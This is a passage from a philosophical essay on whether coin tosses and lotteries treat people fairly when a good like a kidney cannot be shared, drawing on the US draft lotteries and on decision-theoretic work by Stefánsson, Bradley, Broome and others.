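This case is weaker than the choice between the coin and the paper. Bob would probably give up last year's holiday for a 1% chance of living if he could, although the holiday surely did him some good. People facing death may care little about past benefits. So a defender could accept that Bob would happily trade his old chance for a new one and still say that the old one had benefited him.

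Henning also quotes the philosopher Caspar Hare, who writes that if he dies, he is "not significantly better off" for having had a high chance of living, and that if he lives, he is not significantly worse off for having had a low one. Hare's remark about survivors is useful because we can set aside how bad death is. Suppose two people recover equally well from operations, but one had a 90% chance of surviving and the other had 10%. The one with the worse odds might be more shaken or more grateful. But if neither ever learns the odds, it is hard to believe that one has had a better life.

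*Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017), a post on the blog M-Phi, makes a similar point about a found lottery ticket. The post says that once the finder knows the ticket has won, it is irrational to prefer that the ticket came from a smaller lottery with better odds. Stefánsson and Bradley, who deny that rationality requires Chance Neutrality, would disagree. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* also points out that people see a difference between holding a losing ticket and never having had one, but the difference may be that one person was included in the lottery and the other was not.

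### Whether a pure risk is a harm

Philosophers also dispute whether a risk can make someone's life worse when nothing comes of it. If a chance of something good can benefit people even when nothing comes of it, we might expect a chance of something bad to harm them likewise. A pure risk is one that never leads to the harm in question and that the person at risk never knows about. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* gives the example of a woman whose heart condition could kill her if she came under enough stress. She never comes under that much stress, and she dies without learning that she had the condition.

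The legal theorist Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that a risk can be a harm, partly for a reason much like Saunders's. People want chances of benefits and want to avoid chances of harms, and she thinks that satisfying a preference benefits a person and thwarting it harms them. Rowe disagrees in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* He adopts his opponents' definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, and asks how a mere probability could set those interests back.

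In one of Rowe's cases, a gun points at a man on a park bench and will fire if a lottery machine with twenty balls draws number 13. The man knows nothing about it, and another number comes up. Rowe thinks the risk can't have harmed him before someone started the machine, because there was no risk yet, or after the ball came out, because there was no risk left. That leaves the time when the balls were tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor could tell from the causes at work that number 13 wouldn't come up. A guardian of the man's interests who knew this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, just as they would pay nothing to stop someone from firing an empty gun at him.

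Rowe thinks epistemic probabilities aren't harmful either. Suppose a woman tries to shoot a man with a six-chamber revolver that she reasonably believes holds one bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. She thinks she is imposing a one-in-six risk of death, although he is in no danger. She acts wrongly, but a probability that exists only in her mind can't make his life go worse.

Stefánsson replies that objective probabilities exist outside anybody's mind. He understands them as the best possible judgement given all the relevant facts, so the facts determine the risk of a heart attack much as they determine the temperature. It can be too hot for a woman to run safely even if she doesn't know it, and he thinks a risk can set back her interest in safety in the same way. In the lottery case, the harm begins when someone presses the start button, provided that this makes it objectively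 possible for number 13 to come up. If a perfect predictor could rule that out, the objective probability would be zero, and the case couldn't show that objective risks are harmless because the man wouldn't face one.

This is a good answer to Rowe's example, but it may leave very few pure risks. If somebody could always work out in advance which ball would come up, the machine would never put the man at risk unless it was going to kill him. Similarly, if somebody could have worked out how the doctor's coin would land, Bob never had an objective chance and can't have benefited from one. Stefánsson also relies on an interest in safety separate from the interest in avoiding injury. Hot weather matters to a runner because it might make her ill, and it is less clear that the heat sets back any of her interests on a day when she stays indoors.

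The legal philosopher John Oberdiek counts risks as harms for a different reason: they reduce people's safe options. A hidden trap on a path makes it unsafe to walk there, even if nobody does. A reviewer of Oberdiek's work in Jotwell (2013) doubts that this covers every case. If someone secretly fires a revolver at a diner and the chamber is empty, the diner has the same options as before. The reviewer is still sympathetic to Oberdiek's project, and notes that more and more jurisdictions recognise "loss of a chance" in medical malpractice. But a court could award damages for a lost chance without treating the chance as good in itself. Often nobody knows whether proper treatment would have saved the patient, so the lost chance may be the best available measure of the harm the doctor's mistake caused.

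Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defends the claim only for risks that people impose without consent in order to cause harm. Imposing some of these risks denies the victim's moral status and so sets back the victim's interest in dignity. Rowe replies that the woman with the blank insults the man's dignity just as much, although she exposes him to no objective risk. Placani's argument also wouldn't apply to the vaccine programme, since the health authority isn't trying to harm anyone.

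A more limited view is that pure risks harm only people who want to avoid risk for its own sake. Most people seem to want safety because they don't want to get hurt. If someone wants the buses to run on Sunday only so that she can visit her sister, she gains nothing from them if she stays at home. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid a risk only because it might injure them loses nothing if it doesn't. On this view, harm can't be the main reason it is wrong to expose people to danger, because playing Russian roulette with a sleeping person is wrong whether or not that person wants to avoid risk for its own sake. The same distinction weakens Saunders's argument, because although almost everyone wants a chance of a benefit, they mostly want it for the sake of the benefit.

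### Whether risks and chances must go together

Someone who counts pure risks as harms may also have to count failed chances as benefits. Finkelstein accepts this. As Lex Loci (2013) summarises her view, a "chance benefit" advances a person's interests whatever the outcome. Anyone who relies on preferences as she does seems committed to the same conclusion.

The other arguments are harder to apply to the coin toss. Oberdiek's trap removes a path that someone could have chosen, but Bob has no choice to make because he just waits for the result. Placani's argument supports at most the claim that people gain something when others respect their dignity, and giving someone a chance isn't the only way to show respect.

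One could also deny that harms and benefits are mirror images. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, argues that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing comparable benefits, and often more than providing greater ones. Someone who agrees could think that a pure risk of injury is a harm while a failed chance of a rafting trip is worth nothing. But this helps less in the kidney case, because giving Bob a 50% chance of living is the same as reducing his risk of death from 100% to 50%. If a risk of death is a harm, the toss seems to have reduced that harm.

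Whether the toss benefited Bob depends on what happens to the harm of a risk when the risk comes true. If lightning gives two people identical injuries, it would be odd to say that one was harmed more because she had been at much greater risk. Finkelstein argues that the harm of the risk becomes part of the injury when the injury happens, so the risk adds no further harm. But then the toss spared Bob no harm, because his risk of death came true. So on Finkelstein's view, Bob keeps a benefit after losing if we describe the toss as giving him a chance of a kidney, but not if we describe it as reducing his risk of death.

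Her answer also has an odd result in the vaccine case. The risk would have harmed the roughly 49,950 people who survived, but would add nothing to the harm to the fifty who died. So even if pure risks are harms, the risk wouldn't give those who died an additional loss to complain about.

### Hope, planning and dread

Having a chance can also affect a loser's life in more ordinary ways. If Bob has to wait a week for the toss, he may have hope, as he did before the sham toss, and he can plan for either result. He may also spend the week in dread, and might have preferred to hear at the start that he was going to die. If the doctor tosses the coin as soon as she mentions it, he has little time for any of this.

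Hope and dread depend on what Bob believes, so a half chance that nobody tells him about gives him neither. Rowe makes the same distinction about risk: the man on the bench may be terrified if he notices the gun, but his terror is a separate harm from the risk. Planning is a little different, because a true belief usually leads to better plans. A patient who correctly thinks he may live has good reason to ask his employer to keep his job open, but if his doctor has deceived him, he may waste his last week. Even then, the chance is useful because of the plans it supports.

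The effects of a chance on someone's feelings and plans also don't depend much on its size. A cheerful person may get more pleasure from a one-in-forty chance of a rafting trip than an anxious patient gets from a 90% chance of surviving surgery. If the chance were good in itself, it would be worth something even to a patient who felt nothing about it and made no plans. The good that comes from hope and planning gives the chance value as a means, just as a lottery ticket has value when its holder enjoys looking forward to the draw.

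These benefits can still be real, and Bob doesn't lose them when he loses the toss. Saunders adds in a footnote that losers may be happier knowing there was a lottery, because people value fair treatment. Unlike hope, this satisfaction can begin after the coin has landed. But it makes sense only if the toss treated Bob fairly, so it can't explain why the toss was fair.

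## A chance as proof of equal treatment

On 1 December 1969, the officials who ran the American military draft poured 366 capsules into a deep bowl. Each capsule held a date, and the army would call up men in the order their birth dates were drawn. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) explains why nobody should have expected a random order. Officials had filled a box month by month, using a cardboard divider to push each month's capsules in among the earlier ones, so January's capsules were mixed eleven times and December's only once. Someone then shook the box several times, but nobody stirred the bowl, and people drew most of the capsules from near the top.

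Within weeks of the draft lottery, a federal judge in Wisconsin had agreed to hear a test case, Rosenbaum (1970) reported in *Statisticians charge draft lottery was not random*. In a later case, two men argued that the draw should have been more random. The trial court still called it "perfectly fair", reasoning that there had been no discrimination and that officials had not chosen the defendant's number, just as he had not chosen his birthday. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Kotrlik* (1972).

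The draft lottery of 1940 used serial numbers instead of birthdays. Officials emptied capsules for 9,000 numbers into the bowl in batches of about a hundred, in roughly consecutive order. They stirred the capsules with a paddle that witnesses said was too small to reach far down. None of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Fienberg reports that the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 15 × 10^40.

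The poor mixing may have mattered less in 1940 than in 1969, because local draft boards had shuffled the men's cards before numbering them. If they shuffled well, every man had the same chance of getting a lucky number, even if the bowl was badly stirred. In 1969 nobody could shuffle the birthdays, so the odds for men born in December depended on how the box was mixed.

Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, discusses both draws and suggests that people may accept a draw as fair if all the outcomes are equally likely as far as anyone knows. Wasserman, who took up Elster's later question of whether such draws were unfair, also thinks equal epistemic probabilities are enough. An official who doesn't know which dates the bowl makes more likely can't use it to favour anybody. A decision-maker could even rely on an already settled fact, such as whether a newly discovered star cluster has an odd number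 of stars, provided nobody knows the answer yet.

By this standard, the poor mixing did not make the 1969 draw unfair. Captain William Pascoe, the official in charge, said he did not know which end of the box he had poured from. Depending on the end, either the early months or the late months might have fallen to the bottom of the bowl. So even someone who knew the mixing was poor could not have told from that which men it put at risk.

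### Blocking and expressing

Wasserman denies that a draw gives Bob a share of anything, so he cares instead about how the doctor treats Bob. A toss could affect this in two ways.

On what we can call the blocking view, the toss keeps bad reasons out of the decision. Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, calls this a sanitizing effect and argues that every argument for or against drawing lots must ultimately appeal to it. Kornhauser and Sager, who also defended dividing a good by odds, describe the same effect. The doctor assigns heads to Ann and tails to Bob before she knows how the coin will land, so she never has to choose which of them to save, and it makes no difference if she dislikes Bob. The coin would also keep out good reasons, such as a difference in how ill they were. Stone therefore recommends lotteries only when the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones,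 according to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Stone rejects the idea that the toss also compensates the loser. If chances made up for not getting the kidney, the loser should get a larger chance than the winner, but the doctor can't give Bob a better chance of the kidney while giving the kidney to Ann. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (2009), Stone separates fairness of outcomes from fairness of treatment, which can be seen only in the intentions of whoever allocates the good. This would explain how a hospital that tosses a coin could be fairer than one that gives the kidney to Ann without a toss, even though Bob dies in both cases.

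On Wasserman's expressive view, the toss shows Ann and Bob that the doctor regards them as equals. A doctor could block her own prejudice by tossing a coin alone in her office, but that would show the patients nothing. Before officials drew the first numbers in the 1917 draft lottery, the Secretary of War said they had tried to preserve "all those appearances of fairness which are necessary to satisfy the country". Officials had also published the men's serial numbers several days in advance, so that nobody could suspect them of assigning the numbers after the draw.

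The two views can lead to different judgements of the 1969 draw. Nobody's prejudice affected the order, so on the blocking view there is nothing to criticise. But two academics had publicly criticised the 1940 draw, the head of the draft had noted their criticism in a report to the president, and officials had rolled the capsules about on a canvas for the next draw in 1941. Their successors favoured no one by leaving the bowl unstirred, but they arguably showed little concern for the men's chances. A man born in December could resent that without thinking that anyone had meant to disadvantage men born in that month. But his complaint would be about disrespect, and men born in every other month could share it.

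### The biased coin and the birthday die

Henning objects that if a draw matters only because it blocks bad reasons, the objective chances needn't be equal. In his case of the coin that turned out to be biased, the doctor had no bad reason for anything she did, so on this view she has no reason to reconsider the result, even though the loser seems to have a complaint.

Henning offers defenders a partial answer. Nobody can knowingly adopt a false belief, so a doctor who wants a coin she believes is fair has to look for one that is fair as far as she can tell. In practice, someone who holds the blocking view will therefore still try to give people equal chances.

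This answer doesn't work for another case, which Henning adapts from Kornhauser and Sager. A doctor who doesn't know when either patient was born rolls a 365-sided die to choose a day of the year, and saves the patient whose birthday comes next. Suppose Ann's birthday is a week before Bob's. Bob is saved only if the die lands on one of the seven days after Ann's birthday, so his chance is 7 in 365, or about 2%, while Ann's is about 98%. The chances can never be exactly equal, because 365 is an odd number. But the doctor's prejudices can't influence the result, and she doesn't need to believe that the chances are equal.

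Henning argues that the doctor should not treat the two results as equally likely, since she knows that the chances are unequal. This doesn't seem to follow. If she knows nothing about the birthdays, she should think the 98% chance just as likely to be Bob's as Ann's, which gives each of them a probability of ½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.02 = ½ of winning. The die is like a coin with an unknown bias, which Saunders accepts as a fair lottery. Stone argues in *Lotteries and Probability Theory* that we can make sense of what lotteries contribute only if we adopt the logical conception of probability, on which a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. On this conception, Ann and Bob are equally likely to win, because the doctor's evidence supports neither result more than the other.

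So Wasserman could accept the birthday die as a fair lottery, at least among people who don't know the birthdays. If Ann and Bob know each other's birthdays, they will see that Bob is almost certain to lose. And if the doctor later tells Bob he had the same chance as Ann, she will mean only that she didn't know how bad his chance was.

### Simply picking someone

Henning thinks that if rolling a die is acceptable, the doctor doesn't need one. She could save the patient whose birthday comes next, or the first one to blink, or just pick someone. People often pick without thinking that one option is better, as when they stop somebody in a crowded street to ask the time. If psychologists discovered that a rescuer picks the person in the brightest shirt 99 times out of 100, it would follow that people in dull shirts had poor chances. Henning doesn't think the rescuer wronged them, because the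 rescuer never thought that a bright shirt made anybody more worth saving. And if a lifeboat captain had no coin to toss, few people would blame him for just picking.

One could reply that picking is a sort of lottery, since both are arbitrary. Henning answers that a choice's arbitrariness isn't what keeps bad reasons out. There is no good reason to prefer Ann or Bob, so any choice between them that avoids bad reasons will be arbitrary. Similarly, any permissible choice will save no more than one of them, but it would be odd to say that the doctor has a duty to save no more than one.

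A stronger reply is that nobody can be sure they are merely picking. A doctor may honestly believe that she has no preference between two patients and still tend to pick patients of her own race. Henning agrees that doctors should keep racism and sexism out of such decisions, but he points out that these prejudices would also affect the earlier judgement that the patients' claims are equal. A sexist doctor is likely to decide that the man needs the kidney more, and then she wouldn't toss a coin. Henning thinks that if we trust her to recognise a tie, we should trust her to pick. If we don't, we seem to need lotteries even when one patient looks much more deserving than the other, which he thinks goes too far.

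A coin toss can remove some prejudice, but not all of it. Suppose a hospital has 100 kidneys to allocate, each between a man and a woman with equal claims. Its doctors wrongly judge the man's claim to be stronger in 10 cases. They recognise the other 90 as ties but choose the man in 70% of them. Men then get 10 + 63 = 73 of the kidneys. If the doctors toss a coin in the 90 ties, men get about 10 + 45 = 55.

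Hospitals can also check a doctor's judgement about need against test results or a second opinion, but a doctor who picks between patients in equal need has no reasons to check. Henning warns that racists have long distorted even judgements about observable facts. He is right, but a hospital that can't fully correct those judgements can still toss a coin to keep prejudice from deciding ties. I think this is a good argument for tossing coins wherever prejudice is likely, though it gives a lone rescuer with no relevant prejudice little reason to toss one.

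### Proof for the losers

A doctor who simply picks Ann may find it hard to prove to Bob that she isn't prejudiced, even if she isn't. If she tosses a coin in front of both patients, they can see that she isn't favouring either of them. Henning takes this point about transparency from Wasserman. He doubts that private rescuers owe anyone such proof, but he accepts that public institutions may.

He then argues that a quota would be better proof of equal treatment. Suppose a hospital often has to choose between a man and a woman with equal claims. It could alternate between saving a man and saving a woman, and toss a coin once to decide which sex goes first. Everyone would have an equal chance, without the risk that separate tosses would produce a long run of men. But a sexist official would gain nothing by choosing which sex goes first, so the hospital could let him choose instead of tossing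 a coin. It might even let him pick case by case, as long as the totals for men and women came out equal.

Henning stipulates that the people in his example differ in no other way that might attract prejudice. Real patients also differ in race, age and class, and some know people on the hospital board. A hospital could hardly write a quota for every combination of these. A fixed sequence is also easy to exploit. If the next kidney has to go to a woman, an official who wants to help a particular man can hold back his case until a man's turn comes. Elster notes that lotteries remove incentives for opportunistic behaviour because nobody knows who will get what, or when.

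### Chance before the rescuer arrives

Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, argues that a rescuer may not need to toss a coin to decide whom to save, because chance has already assigned people their places. In one example, a monster is about to kill three people on one island in a bay and two on another, and a ranger has time to reach only one island. The philosopher John Taurek, who denied that rescuers must save the larger group, said he would toss a coin in cases like this to give each person a 50% chance of being saved.

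Walden points out that the ranger knows nothing about how people ended up on each island. While he is in his office and knows only the numbers, he should think that any given person has a three-in-five chance of being on the larger island. So he can treat their positions as the result of a lottery, which Walden calls God's Lottery, and save the people on the larger island as its winners. He could instead draw one of the five names and go to that person's island. Given what he knows in the office, each person's chance of rescue would then be ⅗ × ⅗ + ⅖ × ⅖, or 13 in 25. Every procedure gives the five people equal chances, so Walden thinks they are all equally fair, and the ranger should choose the one that saves the most people.

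Somebody might object that once the ranger looks through his binoculars, he can see that the people on the smaller island have no chance if he goes to the larger one. Walden replies that the ranger has learned nothing morally important. If he learned instead that a man on the smaller island was wearing a blue hat, he could work out that the man in the blue hat had no chance, but this wouldn't make a fair plan unfair. Walden also doubts that objective chance favours the coin, since coins and castaways obey the same sort of physical laws. *God's Lottery* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, concludes that the only remaining difference is that the coin could have landed otherwise, and that this probably doesn't matter morally. Other writers think a loser needs a real possibility of winning.

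Walden's argument works less well for Ann and Bob. He admits that one could reverse God's Lottery and call the people on the smaller island the winners, and that the only reason to prefer one version is the number of people on each island. With one patient on each side, that reason disappears. The doctor could say that the patient in the bed by the window wins, but if she has already seen who is in which bed, choosing the bed amounts to choosing the patient. To prevent this in draws that rely on natural events, Elster suggests having one person propose the event and another decide which result goes with which claimant, though tossing a coin would probably be simpler.

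Walden restricts his argument to goods that people can't share, so he doesn't think that the poor have simply lost God's Lottery. He also sets aside the idea that a conventional lottery protects against corruption and gives people confidence in the decision. But on the blocking and expressive views, these are the main reasons for a toss, so his argument doesn't undermine those views.

### Telling Bob that no one ranked him lower

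On either view, the doctor can tell Bob that nobody ranked him below Ann. If he suspects that the hospital passed him over because of his race, or because Ann has a friend on the staff, this answers his suspicion, and a toss he watched is better evidence than the doctor's word. But the doctor could truthfully say the same if she had picked Ann for no reason. The toss would then add only proof, which is worth little to a patient who never doubted the doctor.

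Bob may also trust the doctor completely and still object to dying. She can explain that there was only one kidney, but that would be true even if she hadn't tossed a coin. The health authority can tell the families of the people its vaccine killed that it ranked no one below anyone else, but it could say so truthfully even if it had chosen not to use a safer vaccine.

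## The value of what could have happened

Suppose Ann and Bob both need a kidney, and their hospital has only one. In one case the hospital tosses a coin and Ann wins, and in another it gives her the kidney without a toss. Bob dies in both. Someone could think that what happened in the first case was less bad because Bob could have lived, and still agree that he was no better off. On this view, the toss improved the situation as a whole, so its value doesn't depend on Bob having received a share or a benefit.

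### Diamond's objection

Diamond directed his 1967 argument for the coin at the economist John Harsanyi, who had derived a version of utilitarianism from expected utility theory in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that people's preferences between gambles follow the theory, that an impartial planner's do too, and that the planner goes along with any preference that everyone shares. These assumptions imply that the planner must rank policies by adding up people's utilities, perhaps with different weights.

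Let V(Ann) be the value of Ann's getting the kidney and V(Bob) the value of Bob's getting it. If the planner averages values by probability, and the two results are equally good, then

V(toss) = ½V(Ann) + ½V(Bob) = V(Ann).

So tossing the coin adds nothing. Diamond thought it does add something, because it gives Bob a "fair shake". But then V(toss) would have to be greater than both V(Ann) and V(Bob), which an average of the two can't be.

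The problem arises even without averaging. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) traces it to a weaker principle, State Dominance. According to this principle, one option is at least as good overall as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

| | Coin would land heads | Coin would land tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
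| Give the kidney to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

Both options have the same result on heads and different but equally good results on tails, so State Dominance implies that the options are equally good. This is a problem not only for utilitarians. As Stefánsson explains in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, standard theories that give extra weight to the worst off also imply State Dominance if they depend only on how people end up.

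Harsanyi's side accepts State Dominance and denies that the toss is better. Diamond's side thinks the toss is better and that the principle doesn't hold for a planner choosing for other people. According to Stefánsson, Diamond accepted a closely related principle for individuals choosing for themselves. The legal theorist Matthew Adler considers this combination of views unstable. Broome accepts State Dominance and also thinks the toss is better, but he rejects the way the table describes the outcomes.

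### Adding the draw to the outcome

The table treats "Ann gets the kidney" as one outcome, whether or not there was a toss. Broome distinguishes between Ann's getting the kidney after a fair draw and her getting it without one. If a fair draw adds an amount *f* to the value of either result, then

V(toss) = ½[V(Ann) + *f*] + ½[V(Bob) + *f*] = V(Ann) + *f*.

The toss is now better than the gift, even though the planner still averages over the possible outcomes. Even a utilitarian could accept this if unfair treatment harms the person who suffers it, as Broome suggests it may, because *f* would then be part of that person's welfare.

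The danger is that redescribing outcomes in this way can make any preference look rational. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples seems irrational, but could claim that having an apple when the alternative is a pear is a different outcome from having an apple when the alternative is a plum. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The fairness of a draw presumably meets this condition, and the colour of the coin doesn't.

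Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, think it isn't enough to label one outcome fair, because the label doesn't explain what about the toss makes it fair. They also mention that the label conflicts with the standard version of expected utility theory, which assumes that any outcome could follow in any state of the world. On that assumption, there should be an option on which Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw whether the coin lands heads or tails. But if Ann gets the kidney either way, the draw isn't fair.

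Stefánsson doesn't think anyone can prove Broome's descriptions wrong. He sees the choice between Broome's descriptions and his own as a choice between models, which depends on what the model is for. He wants to know what attitude a planner should take to risk, and labelling an outcome "after a fair draw" already assumes part of the answer.

### A toss that nobody hears about

Now suppose that neither patient ever learns how the hospital chose. Then Bob doesn't spend a week in hope or dread, or make plans around the toss. He can't take satisfaction in fair treatment or resent unfair treatment. The toss doesn't prove to him that the doctor was unprejudiced, and it can't express anything to him, which Wasserman's view seems to require it to do. If the toss still seems better than the gift, it must be for some other reason.

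But a secret toss would still keep the doctor's prejudices out of the decision. To rule out that explanation too, we have to add that she has no prejudices and would have been just as likely to pick Bob. The case also leaves open whether the chance benefited Bob without his knowing, or whether unfair treatment can harm someone who never finds out.

The more we remove from the case, the less obvious it is that the coin was worth tossing. Someone who felt strongly that the doctor should toss it may feel this much less strongly if the doctor is unprejudiced and nobody will ever know what she did. If any of the feeling is left, it may be the thought that Bob could have won.

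### What would have happened on tails

In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, Stefánsson (2015) uses this kind of thought to explain why people care about fair chances. His theory is a form of modal consequentialism, which holds that the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened. Suppose the coin would have landed heads at both hospitals. Ann gets the kidney at each, but if the coin had landed tails, Bob would have got it at the hospital with the toss, while Ann would still have got it at the other. Anyone who thinks the outcome at the hospital with the toss is better must reject what Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, the view that only the actual world matters.

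The economist Paul Samuelson defended ethical actualism in 1952. He argued that because a coin can't land both heads and tails, what we would get if it landed one way shouldn't affect how we judge what we get if it lands the other way. Broome quotes him with some sympathy and asks how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer by appealing to regret. Someone who turns down a secure job for an exciting one and then becomes unemployed may find unemployment worse because they could have avoided it. This idea may also explain a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, most people prefer a certain £2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of £2,500, a 66 per cent chance of £2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most people also prefer a 33 per cent chance of £2,500 to a 34 per cent chance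 of £2,400. Expected utility theory rules out this combination of preferences, because the second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of £2,400 removed from both options. These preferences make sense together if getting nothing is worse for someone who could have had £2,400 for certain.

To represent such preferences, Bradley and Stefánsson extend a decision theory devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, so that it covers statements about what would have happened. Let V(Ann; Bob) be the value of Ann's getting the kidney when Bob would have got it had the coin landed the other way. To prefer the toss, the planner only has to think that V(Ann; Bob) is greater than V(Ann; Ann). Suppose, for illustration, that saving either patient is worth 100, and that it is worth another 4 if the other patient would have lived on the other side of the coin. Then

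V(toss) = ½ × 104 + ½ × 104 = 104,

while giving the kidney to Ann is worth 100. The value of the toss is still an average, but of outcomes that include what would have happened otherwise.

The theory has an advantage over accounts that rely on Bob's prospects. His chance of living is gone once the coin has landed, but it is still true that he would have lived if it had landed tails. This also helps explain why the doctor shouldn't keep tossing. After one fair toss, there is already a way Bob could have lived, and a second toss would only add another.

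But too many things could have happened. If the doctor at the second hospital chose alphabetically, Bob would have lived if he had been named Aaron and Ann had been named Zoe. Nobody thinks this makes his death less bad. The theory needs a way to pick out which possibilities count, and one way is the political theorist Kai Spiekermann's idea that a loser "could easily have won". Bradley and Stefánsson admit that they explain the preference for a toss only in part, because they don't explain why counterfactuals have moral value.

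The comparison with regret is also imperfect. What could have happened makes unemployment worse mainly because the unemployed person thinks about it and feels bad. If neither patient hears about the toss, nobody feels bad in this way. The job example shows that lost possibilities can matter by affecting people, but after a secret toss they would have to matter without affecting anyone.

This raises the objection that the extra 4 may not be good for anyone. It isn't good for Ann, since she gets the same kidney either way. If it isn't good for Bob either, it belongs to no one, and many philosophers doubt that a situation can be better without being better for somebody. Egalitarians face a similar objection, because they seem to imply that blinding the sighted would be an improvement in one way if it made everybody equal. They can answer that an improvement in one way may still be terrible overall.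 Defenders of the toss don't need that answer, since the toss needn't make anyone worse off. But if the value belongs to no one, the doctor can't tell Bob's family that he received it.

### Chances that lose value as they grow

In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson avoid that objection by treating the value as one for the patients. They rely on a theory called chance-sensitive utility, from their earlier work on how individuals view risk. But they begin with a more general result about when a toss is better, which is easiest to see with money.

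Suppose a planner can give $100 to Ann or toss a coin for it between her and Bob. The planner dislikes inequality and thinks $100 for Ann and nothing for Bob is only as good as $40 each. If a half chance of $100 is as good for each of them as a certain $50, the toss is as good as $50 each, and the planner should toss the coin. If Ann and Bob are so cautious that the half chance is worth only $30 to each of them, the planner should give Ann the money. In general, if Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk and the planner prefers whatever is better for both of them, the toss is better exactly when the planner dislikes inequality more than they dislike risk.

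This is awkward for theories that allow rational people to be especially cautious. In one such theory, defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, the weight people give a probability can be smaller than the probability itself. If Ann and Bob both square their probabilities, a half chance of the kidney is worth a quarter of a kidney to each of them. The toss is then worth half a kidney in total, so a planner who adds up their prospects should give the kidney to Ann to spare them the risk.

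Chance-sensitive utility allows the opposite. A half chance can be worth more than half of the good, because the value of an outcome may depend on the lottery that led to it. In symbols, where *L* is a lottery and each outcome *z* has probability *p*(*z*),

V(*L*) = the sum of *p*(*z*) × V(*z*, *L*).

Suppose that surviving is worth 100 to Bob and that a half chance of surviving is worth 60. Half of 100 is only 50, so if surviving is worth 100 whatever the odds were, dying after losing a fair toss must be worth 20, because ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60. After the toss, the winner has 100 and the loser has 20, for a total of 120. If the doctor gives the kidney to Ann without a toss, the total is 100.

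These figures are invented, but any figures that make a half chance of survival worth more than half as much as survival itself will require a similar adjustment. Either the loser benefits from having had the chance, or the survivor is better off for having nearly died. Both are hard to believe when the patients never learn about the toss.

In their earlier work the two philosophers claimed only that chances can be good in themselves for people who value them that way. They now argue that a chance is good for people even if they don't care about having one. They cite people's choices about Ellsberg's urn, which are easy to explain if chances have diminishing value. But these choices show what people prefer, so they give little support to a claim about people who have no such preference. If Bob wants only to live, the 60 seems to include his 50% chance twice.

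The theory also doesn't always favour equal chances. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that if chances lose value at different rates for different people, an unequal lottery may do more good. They expect this to favour the more venturesome person, but that depends on the figures. Suppose that a chance *p* is worth √*p* to Ann, who is venturesome, and *p* to Bob. A fair toss is then worth about 0.71 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob, or 1.21 in total. Giving Ann a quarter chance and Bob three quarters is worth 0.5 + 0.75, or 1.25, so the planner should give Ann the worse odds because even a small chance is worth a lot to her. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a planner who knows little about people's attitudes should treat them as equal, and that basing odds on attitudes would encourage people to become less cautious. A planner who also cared about equal chances for their own sake would have a reason to prefer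 the fair toss whatever the patients are like.

### Helping the person who is likelier to die

Stefánsson also defends the toss with a principle that doesn't mention lotteries. In one example, Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has a two-thirds chance, but they are alike in every other way that matters. We can raise either man's chance by ten percentage points, but not both. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, but Stefánsson thinks it is evidently better to help Ahmed. We could justify this to Bogart by saying that he was already more likely to live, whereas we could say nothing similar to Ahmed if we helped Bogart.

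The principle is a version of one named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, on which it is better to give a fixed benefit to the worse off of two people. Stefánsson applies it to chances of survival. If Ann is certain to live and Bob has no chance of living, the doctor can transfer half of Ann's chance to Bob by tossing a coin to decide who lives. The principle implies that this is better.

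The principle is modest because it applies only when the two people would fare equally well if they survived and their deaths would affect others in the same way. Stefánsson also prefers giving priority to low chances over valuing equality between chances. If equality had value of its own, cutting Bogart's chance to 50% would be an improvement in one way, even if it helped nobody.

Someone who cares only about how people end up will deny that Ahmed has the stronger claim. The help has a one-in-ten chance of saving a life whoever gets it, and either man would lose just as much by dying. On this view, Ahmed's lower chance of survival is no reason to favour him. Stefánsson replies that we sympathise more with the person in greater danger, as we do with the person who is poorer. But a man in danger who survives the year may never be badly off, whereas a poor person already is.

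The principle also seems to require the doctor to toss the coin again. After Bob loses but before the transplant, his chance is zero and Ann's is close to one. In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson answers that the toss was the best way to settle the patients' claims, and nothing has changed those claims since. He contrasts this with a mine that collapses on a single miner. The miners may have drawn lots to decide who went in, but the accident gives the trapped man a new and stronger claim to help. The contrast is plausible, but it means that low chances matter only when nobody has already settled the claims fairly.

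Stefánsson still has to explain why a planner may violate State Dominance. He imagines two women, one who likes to take risks with her own welfare and one who is cautious. A planner can give one of them a gamble with equal chances of leaving her at a welfare level of 30 or 70, and give the other a certain 50. Both women want the gamble to go to the one who likes risk. But however the gamble turns out, giving it to the cautious woman would have produced the same two welfare levels, with the women's places swapped. An impartial planner who accepts State Dominance must therefore be indifferent about who gets the gamble. Stefánsson compares this to not caring who gets chocolate ice cream and who gets vanilla, when each woman prefers a different flavor and both could have the one they want.

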